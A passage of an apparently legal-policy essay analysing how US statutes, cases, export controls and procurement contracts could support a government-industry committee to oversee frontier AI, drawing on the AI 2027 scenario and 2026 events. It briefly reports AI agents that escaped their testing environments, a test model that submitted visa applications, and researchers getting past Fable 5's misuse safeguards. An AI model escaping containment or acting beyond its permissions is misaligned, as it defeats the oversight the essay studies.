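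The agreement produced modest results. FEMA organized working groups on protective equipment, medical devices, test kits, drugs and medical gases, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The protective equipment group produced findings and recommendations by spring 2021. The groups on devices, test kits and drugs met between June and August 2021 and found no need to keep meeting. But FEMA officials valued the lasting list of industry contacts and thought they could set up a similar agreement faster next time.

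The main failure was delay. FEMA started work on the agreement in April 2020, published it on August 17, held the first meeting to implement it in October and announced the first plan of action in December. FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement came too late to have a meaningful impact and duplicated other efforts. The FEMA officials partly blamed the statute's waiting periods, and in November 2024 FEMA asked Congress to relax them in emergencies.

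The Department of Transportation has had a better experience with two agreements from the 1980s and 1990s. They give the government access to cargo transport and refueling ships if the country mobilizes for war, and officials told GAO that the agreements had been useful for regular planning with the shipping industry. Section 708 seems to work better when the government sets up an agreement before it needs one. In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4 almost as soon as it is formed, so FEMA's timetable would have been much too slow.

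### An agreement among frontier labs

The secretary of commerce could sponsor an agreement for frontier AI and invite the leading labs to join. The finding of a threat would be fairly easy to make, because the law only requires conditions that "may" threaten national defense. Evidence that new models could attack critical infrastructure would probably be enough.

A pause also fits section 708 better than it fits Title I. Until 2009, an agreement had to serve defense by developing preparedness programs and expanding productive capacity and supply. Congress then removed those words, and an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense". An opponent would point out that the section's heading still refers to expanding production, but a heading is weak evidence against a deliberate change to the text.

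The labs might begin with a plan of action for sharing safety work. Each lab could send its test results, reports of dangerous behavior and training schedule to a government team, which would warn the others when necessary without revealing whose model was involved. With only a handful of labs, though, removing the names wouldn't hide much. The team would also need enough technical skill to understand what it received, or the labs would have to exchange the details directly.

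A second plan could provide for a pause. It would have to define which training runs or uses must stop, who checks that they have stopped, and when they may resume. The Attorney General would have to ask whether something less restrictive, such as shared testing or a pause on internal use alone, would achieve the same purpose. An open-ended halt to all frontier training would be difficult to justify on that standard, but a 60-day pause on models with one specific dangerous ability would be much easier. If the labs negotiated both plans in advance and left the second inactive, the sponsor could activate it quickly when a case like Agent-4 arose.

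Section 708 could also have helped with the merger of AI projects in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The rivals' leaders have agreed to the merger, so the president mainly needs to protect them from antitrust claims. But the Attorney General would first have to find that nothing short of combining most of the industry's computing power would achieve the agreement's purpose.

Section 708 doesn't forbid executives from voting in such a committee, but the sponsor would have to treat the vote as a recommendation and make a real decision about it. If the executives outvoted the officials and the labs carried out the result over the sponsor's objection, the labs would lose the antitrust defense. They would then be competitors who had agreed to restrict output, and the transcript of their discussion could be used as evidence against them.

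### Companies that leave or never join

FEMA's agreement allowed any company to leave on 15 days' written notice, provided it met the obligations it had already taken on. Section 708 doesn't set the notice period, so an agreement among labs could require longer notice, though that might discourage labs from signing.

FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) explained that a company that leaves the agreement has no protection for its future actions. This gives a lab a reason to stay if it wants to keep coordinating with the others. A lab that leaves to resume training doesn't need the protection, because it is competing again, which antitrust law allows.

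The agreement doesn't bind companies that haven't joined it. A lab that refused the invitation, a startup that nobody invited or a company in China could keep training during a pause and catch up with the members, who would have a stronger reason to leave with each month that passed. The sponsor can invite more companies but can't make them join. The government would need a different power to stop outsiders, and Title I is a doubtful basis for a pause.

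Section 708 has one clear advantage over Title I, which lapses whenever Congress fails to renew it in time. Section 708 is one of the few parts of the DPA with no sunset, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so an agreement among labs could continue even while most of the statute had lapsed. The DPA's definition of national defense is not permanent, however. If it lapsed, the labs would still have their antitrust defense, but the government might find it harder to show that a new agreement about AI served "national defense" in the ordinary sense of the words.

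## Bodies created by the president alone

A president who finds section 708 too slow could create a joint body by executive order. But if a lab refused to follow one of the body's decisions, the president would have to show a court the legal source of his power over the lab. The leading case on this question is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

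### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was in a dispute with the steel companies over pay. A federal wage board recommended a raise, but the companies wouldn't pay it unless the government let them raise prices by more than its price controls allowed. The union postponed its strike for 99 days, then called it for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a strike would endanger the supply of weapons to the troops. On April 8, he signed an executive order telling his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer called on the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, under his direction.

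Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already waited longer than 80 days. When Congress wrote the Act, it considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. Two other statutes did allow seizures, including the DPA, whose Title II was still in force, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. Its lawyers argued that the DPA's procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis and relied instead on the president's general constitutional powers, including those he held as commander in chief.

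The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to order the seizure of the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorized it, and being commander in chief didn't entitle Truman to take private property at home to prevent a strike. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

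Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other justices dissented. They argued that Truman was only keeping the steel mills running until Congress could act, since he had reported to Congress the next morning and promised to follow its decision. A president could similarly defend an order to stop using a model like Agent-4 as a temporary freeze until Congress could act. That argument failed during a war, so it seems less likely to succeed in peacetime. Still, a judge might be more willing to accept it if the model were already attacking power stations.

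A trial judge ruled against Truman three weeks after he seized the steel mills, but an appeals court let the government keep them while the case continued. The Supreme Court ruled less than eight weeks after the seizure. That is fast for litigation, but an AI lab that obeyed an order for eight weeks could lose its lead over its rivals.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about the subject. No other justice joined it, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court called his scheme the accepted framework for cases of this kind.

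| What Congress has done | The president's power | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | A DPA priority order for an existing model |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | An order to pause a model, if Congress has left the question open |
| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | At its weakest | Seizing a lab's datacenters, since Congress repealed the DPA's power to requisition property |

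Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem. A president in this category can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit.

An order to pause a model is harder to classify. The government would argue that Congress has never decided who may halt the training of an AI model. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements with foreign governments. But presidents have no comparable history of stopping companies from developing software. A lab would reply, with what seems the better argument, that Congress has provided for such emergencies through the DPA, which allows compulsory orders and voluntary agreements on certain conditions. A president who ignored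 those conditions would be acting much as Truman did when he ignored the Taft-Hartley Act.

A committee's vote wouldn't change which of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power applies, because the categories depend on what Congress has done. Even if ten respected officials and executives voted unanimously to pause a model, the president's order would have no more legal authority than if he had decided alone. The vote might help persuade a judge that the danger was real.

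### The accord of September 2026

President Trump has so far mostly avoided this problem by asking AI companies to agree. On September 29, 2026, he signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with the leaders of six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

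Each company agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' findings. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

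Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no penalties or timeline and is very unlikely to be an enforceable contract. Courts generally look for signs that the parties meant to take on legal duties and for terms definite enough to apply, and a voluntary page about "robust" controls offers little evidence of either. The signers left binding rules for later, agreeing only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating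 ambition*).

A company that signed and then did nothing could still be sued. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. If a lab advertised that an independent auditor checked its models when none did, the FTC could bring a similar case. Investors might also sue if they bought shares because of a false statement about safety. These suits would be about misleading people, and wouldn't give Trump or a committee any right to tell the lab what to do.

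The accord also encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* calls this an overlooked concession by Trump. But an accord isn't a voluntary agreement under section 708, so it gives the companies no antitrust defense, even with the president's signature. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to buy up surplus gasoline, which raised prices. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had provided a way to get immunity and the companies hadn't used it.

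The accord has no joint committee, but Trump raised the possibility of one on the same day. He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. The Straits Times reported only that he was considering the committee, and he didn't say who might sit on it. The committee in *AI 2027* is about the same size. If Trump had filled his with officials and executives who voted, it would have been a real joint body. As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that he had created it.

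### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump instead announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment; and Emil Michael, who oversees technology at the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

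The Force has no statutory authority, budget or place in the structure of government, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), published when Trump announced it. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends on February 12, 2027. At the meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

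That week, the four leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord.

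The White House may also be drawing on expertise elsewhere in the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the center's independence.

None of the Force's named members is a company executive, and there is no public sign that any company has a vote. Kupor used to be a venture capitalist and Michael used to work at Uber, but both now hold federal jobs. The Force is therefore a group of officials that consults companies, not a joint body. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members plan to engage with frontier developers throughout their work.

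Executives could have a more formal role in the risk report, which will come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump set up the council by executive order in January 2025. The order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2025), allows up to 24 members, most of them from outside the federal government. It lets the president appoint company executives, who could then help write the advice that the Force receives. But the council advises the president and can't give orders to companies.

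### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 because it worried that private interests were influencing the government through advisory groups that met out of public view. The Act generally covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice if even one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal officer or employee.

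An advisory committee covered by FACA must file a charter before it meets. Its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. It must announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and release its records, though it can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets. A federal officer must call or approve each meeting. For example, the *Charter* (2026) of the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board requires the officer to attend every meeting in full. The board expects to meet four times a year and will end after two years unless the department renews it.

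FACA also limits these committees to giving advice, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The president or a federal officer must decide what to do with the advice. A directive can't give a committee power beyond the president's own.

In *In re Cheney* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided when an outsider counts as a member of a government group. President George W. Bush had set up a group in 2001 to develop energy policy. Vice President Dick Cheney led it, and its formal members were all government officials. Judicial Watch, which campaigns for open government, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for its records. They claimed that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice, which would have brought the group under FACA.

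The court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. It held that an outsider is a member only if the president has given that person a vote on the committee's decisions or, if the committee works by consensus, a veto over them. People who attend meetings, present proposals and persuade everyone else are still not members. The judges were concerned that a broader test would make it harder for the president to get confidential advice. They also accepted sworn statements from officials that only federal employees had belonged to the group, so the plaintiffs never searched its files for evidence of who had really made the decisions.

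Under this test, FACA doesn't apply to the Force as Trump has described it, even if AI executives attend every meeting. But it would apply if the Force gave the head of a lab a vote on its recommendations. The same is true of the working group on the accord, where it might be more natural to give the signers a vote.

The test is easy for officials to apply, but it measures influence poorly. Zuckerberg had no vote in any government body when he reportedly drafted the accord, yet he probably influenced it more than most committee members do their committee's report. A president who wants executives' help without holding public meetings can ask them to write drafts and let only officials vote.

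Another way around the Act is an exemption for committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets up or uses, if the director finds that national security prevents them from complying. Clayton is the director and also leads the Force, so he might try to use this exemption if executives joined the Force. A court could object that the Force belongs to the president, not to Clayton's office.

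An industry-run body might also fall outside FACA. The Council on Foreign Relations predicts that Clayton will let the six companies set up an organization to write safety standards, with the Force offering voluntary guidance. It compares this to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers and which Clayton dealt with as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Public Citizen v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that FACA didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that advised the government on choosing judges. An AI standards body that the companies founded and paid for could make a similar argument. But it would lack the financial regulator's power over companies that dislike its rules, because that power comes from securities law, which requires most brokers to join. Microsoft and Amazon could stay out, as they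 did with the accord.

A joint body like the one in *AI 2027* would face legal problems whether it advised the president or made decisions itself. If it advised the president, the executives' votes would make it an advisory committee under FACA, which would require a charter, public notice of its meetings and a balance of views among its members. A committee made up only of lab executives and the officials who buy from them might fail the last requirement. If it made decisions, the president could argue that FACA doesn't apply, since federal regulations exempt committees that mainly carry out government functions. But the executives would then be exercising government power without the appointment that the Constitution requires for federal officers.

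Outsiders can enforce FACA to some extent. In *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020), a trial judge found that a presidential commission on policing had violated the Act by meeting privately and drawing its members almost entirely from law enforcement. He ordered it to stop work until it complied, though he later let it publish its report with a disclaimer. A case against a body that answers directly to the president would be harder, because FACA gives nobody a right to sue and the general law under which people usually challenge federal agencies doesn't apply to the president. Even a successful lawsuit would only delay a committee or make it work in public, and wouldn't settle whether labs had to obey it.

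### What an executive order can do

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order binds officials but does not control what OpenAI and Anthropic call their products. Basu reported that Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

An order creating a joint body would have the same limit. It could require officials to consider the body's advice before they act. The president could also use it to invite executives to take part and ask them for information, as a June 2026 executive order did in asking labs to give the government voluntary early access to their models. But the order couldn't by itself fine a lab for declining to take part or force a lab to carry out the body's decisions.

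Each official on such a body would still have the powers of his own office, and those powers could make the Force's warning to AI companies serious. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, and Stan reported in early October that the agency was expected to issue formal demands within weeks. Michael's department is a major customer for AI and can place priority orders under the DPA. His reporting system could start as voluntary, and the president could try to make it compulsory with the DPA's power to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023. To use most of the Commerce Department's powers over industry, the body would need the help of the commerce secretary, who isn't among the members named so far.

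An official who uses one of these powers must stay within its purpose. If a lab ignored the Force and an agency then punished it under an unrelated law, the lab could argue that the agency's stated reason was a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because its explanation appeared contrived. A lab that sued might use as evidence a public warning that the Force won't tolerate certain conduct.

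Congress can give a body a firmer legal basis. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defense policy law, required the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, and listed senior defense officials as members. The president can't abolish that committee with a social media post, as he could the Force. But the committee was set up within one department, and its statutory basis doesn't by itself let it give orders to AI companies.

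Congress also controls the money. Agencies can lend a presidential body staff and office space for a while, but a 1944 law generally stops a federal agency that has existed for more than a year from spending money unless Congress has specifically provided for it. The Force's leaders could argue that the law doesn't apply because the Force is only a group of officials who already have jobs. That argument would be much harder to make for a joint body with its own auditors, secure computers and technical staff.

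## Export controls and the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The commerce secretary can use export controls to restrict what American companies send or reveal to foreigners. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market by letter, without a new law or a court order. It was the most significant government intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

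### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory letter

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a lab could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The lab and the government could also choose those partners together.

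*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order therefore created no licensing system, but a later section preserves every agency's existing legal authority, so the Commerce Department could still use the licensing powers it already had.

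A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them identify software vulnerabilities.

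The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested the technique on other models and found that several weaker ones, including a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities.

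Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the letter. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

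On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

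According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked but did not order OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said that it would release the model more widely within weeks and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

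### How a rule about foreigners stopped a product at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Unlike Title I of the DPA, it has no expiry date. Commerce usually publishes rules listing which items need a license and for which destinations. But it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally involves. Commerce had used these letters fairly often to block sales of advanced chips to China.

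Lutnick's letter affected people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, but a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco does. So the letter covered some of Anthropic's researchers, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the problem.

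Americans lost access, although the letter didn't forbid serving them, because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. Guessing wrong was risky because a willful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under Title I. A lab that verified its customers' identities in advance could keep serving Americans under a similar letter, though it would still lose its foreign customers.

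Commerce can move quickly because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they don't have to approve "is informed" letters.

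Once a company needs a license, Commerce can also attach conditions to the license. These could include measures the government has no direct power to order, such as a longer testing period or a new safeguard. Anthropic's case never reached the stage of a formal license, but the company's promises served much the same purpose as license conditions.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds for the letter, but neither fits it well. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation allows "is informed" letters when military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might obtain an item. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)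 called unprecedented. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public notice process that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology.

The larger problem is that a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model. The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power.

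Commerce could plausibly reply that access to Fable 5 might eventually give away the technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on a large number of its answers, a process called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable 5 probably isn't an export just because it could be used for distillation.

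Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could qualify. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were failing badly. Commerce would have a much stronger legal case for controlling only the model's weights, though that would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users.

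No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next lab to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty, and courts tend to defer to the government on exports.

### The dispute over licensing

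Critics said that the United States now had a licensing system for frontier AI, despite what the June 2 order claimed. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the government didn't want to admit it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the letter as the mandatory preclearance that the order had ruled out, with even less process. Lutnick's wording when he lifted the controls supported their case. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

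The administration described the export controls as a last resort against one uncooperative company. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to the June 2 order and its voluntary framework as the government's current policy.

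As the administration says, no published rule makes every lab ask permission, and "is informed" letters are a familiar tool. But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward under a voluntary framework, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't. After hearing that, a lab has little reason to treat the framework as optional. By July, the administration was also dictating which organizations could use some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to CNBC's sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House called participation voluntary.

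The critics therefore describe more accurately how the system works in practice. But an ordinary licensing system would give companies more protection, because they could read the criteria and appeal a refusal. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority and a way for companies to respond. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

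That month, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, broadened the threat. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He also said "You can't give models the control over humans" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

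Michael can't send an export letter himself, because that power belongs to the Commerce Department. He would have to persuade the commerce secretary or the president. His warning could also help a lab argue in court that the security reason given for an export letter was a pretext.

### Emergency economic and communications powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions that involve foreign interests, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. IEEPA is better suited to controlling remote access than export rules are, since the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The president could use it to cut off users in a hostile country. It is a poor basis for stopping an American lab from using its own model at home, especially if the danger comes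 from the model itself and no foreigner is involved.

Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge relied partly on that limit when he blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the app. A lab could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further in the tariff case, *Learning Resources*. It reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't cover tariffs, because tariffs are taxes, the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and no earlier president had found a tariff power in the statute. The ruling left intact IEEPA's express power to prohibit transactions, so it wouldn't prevent a ban on Chinese access to a model. But it would be a serious obstacle if a president used IEEPA to make labs submit every new model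 for approval, because the statute doesn't mention that power.

The tariff ruling could also help a lab challenge a letter like Lutnick's, although the letter rested on a different statute. Commerce has to stretch the word "export" to cover answering a prompt, much as Trump stretched "regulate" to cover a tax.

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is more drastic. If the president proclaims that the country is at war or threatened with war, he can close wire communication facilities or have the government take them over, and must pay the owners fair compensation. President Franklin Roosevelt used it to control and close radio stations during the Second World War. A president might claim that a datacenter serving customers over the internet is a wire communication facility, but training a model is computation, not communication. Section 606 also contains no rules on how a company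 should build or test its products.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considered both statutes a month before the June order, when the administration was weighing a review system for new models. It concluded that courts would probably reject either one as a basis for compulsory vetting. It didn't discuss export controls, which the government later used.

### Enforcing a committee's vote with export controls

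Suppose a joint body voted to delay a model's release for 60 days and the lab refused. The commerce secretary could send the lab an export-control letter the same day. The lab would have a respectable legal argument against the letter, but it would lose customers while it waited for a judge to rule. Anthropic had an additional reason to avoid a long legal fight, because it had confidentially filed to go public weeks before Lutnick's letter. Most labs in that position would probably accept the delay, even though the joint body had no authority to order it.

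The same pressure could get a lab to change a model. The five senators asked what legal authority the government relies on when it tells a lab to modify a model and mentions export controls as the alternative. A committee could use such a threat to make a lab change a document like OpenBrain's Spec, even though the Export Control Reform Act gives nobody the power to rewrite it.

But the committee would depend entirely on the commerce secretary and the president, who could ignore any vote they disliked. Both officials would have reason to use the threat sparingly. The senators warned that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic withdrew its models. A letter would come too late if a lab had already published its model's weights, because export rules generally don't cover published software.

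Export controls would have been least useful for the committee's most important decision in *AI 2027*, which was whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. A letter could have barred foreign employees from using the model, but by then the government had demanded security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models, and clearances generally go only to US citizens. Employees who were US citizens could have kept using Agent-4 without exporting anything.

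## Procurement contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract could govern the decision about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which export controls could not, because a company can make binding promises about how it runs its own business. The scenario's Oversight Committee depends on such a promise. The government can use its spending as leverage by refusing to sign or renew a contract that lacks the clause it wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was the first serious test of what the government can lawfully do to a frontier lab that refuses a clause.

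### Writing a committee into a contract

A clause creating a joint body would have to specify who picks the members, which decisions need a vote and what the company must do after a vote. It could also bar the company from releasing a new model to the public until a majority of members approved.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has already signed similar agreements with groups of companies, in which a management committee ran the project and each company had one vote. DARPA kept the right to approve some decisions, such as changes to funding or membership. This arrangement is legally simpler than having officials and executives vote together, because the companies decide what they will do and the government decides whether to keep paying for it.

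The committee's votes couldn't bind the government, because only a contracting officer with written authority can change a federal contract or promise more money. Procurement rules also bar agencies from hiring contractors for inherently governmental work, such as setting policy or directing federal employees. So the clause could let executives vote on their lab's actions but not the Pentagon's.

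Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which prescribes many of their terms. "Other transaction" agreements, the kind OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*, are exempt from most of it, so the two sides can negotiate nearly everything, including how either can end the agreement. Anthropic's July 2025 deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, was one of these agreements.

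This flexibility makes such an agreement well suited to setting up an unusual committee. But Congress authorized the Pentagon to use these agreements for research and prototypes, and for production if a prototype succeeds. A committee that supervises how a lab builds a military prototype fits that purpose well. If the committee also controlled the lab's consumer products, or its internal use of every model, the lab could later argue that the clause went beyond what the Pentagon had authority to buy.

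### Whom the clause binds

A committee clause normally binds the contractor only for work under that contract. A promise about a model built for the Pentagon doesn't cover the lab's public chatbot unless the contract includes it. The contractor can pass the clause on to its subcontractors, which matters because labs often sell to the government through cloud companies and defense firms.

The clause binds only the lab that signs it, but the government could offer the same clause to each rival lab, as Hegseth did with the "any lawful use" term. A lab that sold nothing to the government could ignore it.

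The president might try to require a committee clause in every agency's AI contracts, using a 1949 law that lets him set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. Courts have limited how presidents can use that law. Several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use it to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. It held that the order regulated labor relations in conflict with a labor statute, even though it did so through purchasing. A lab could make a similar argument against a clause that reached far beyond the products the government was buying.

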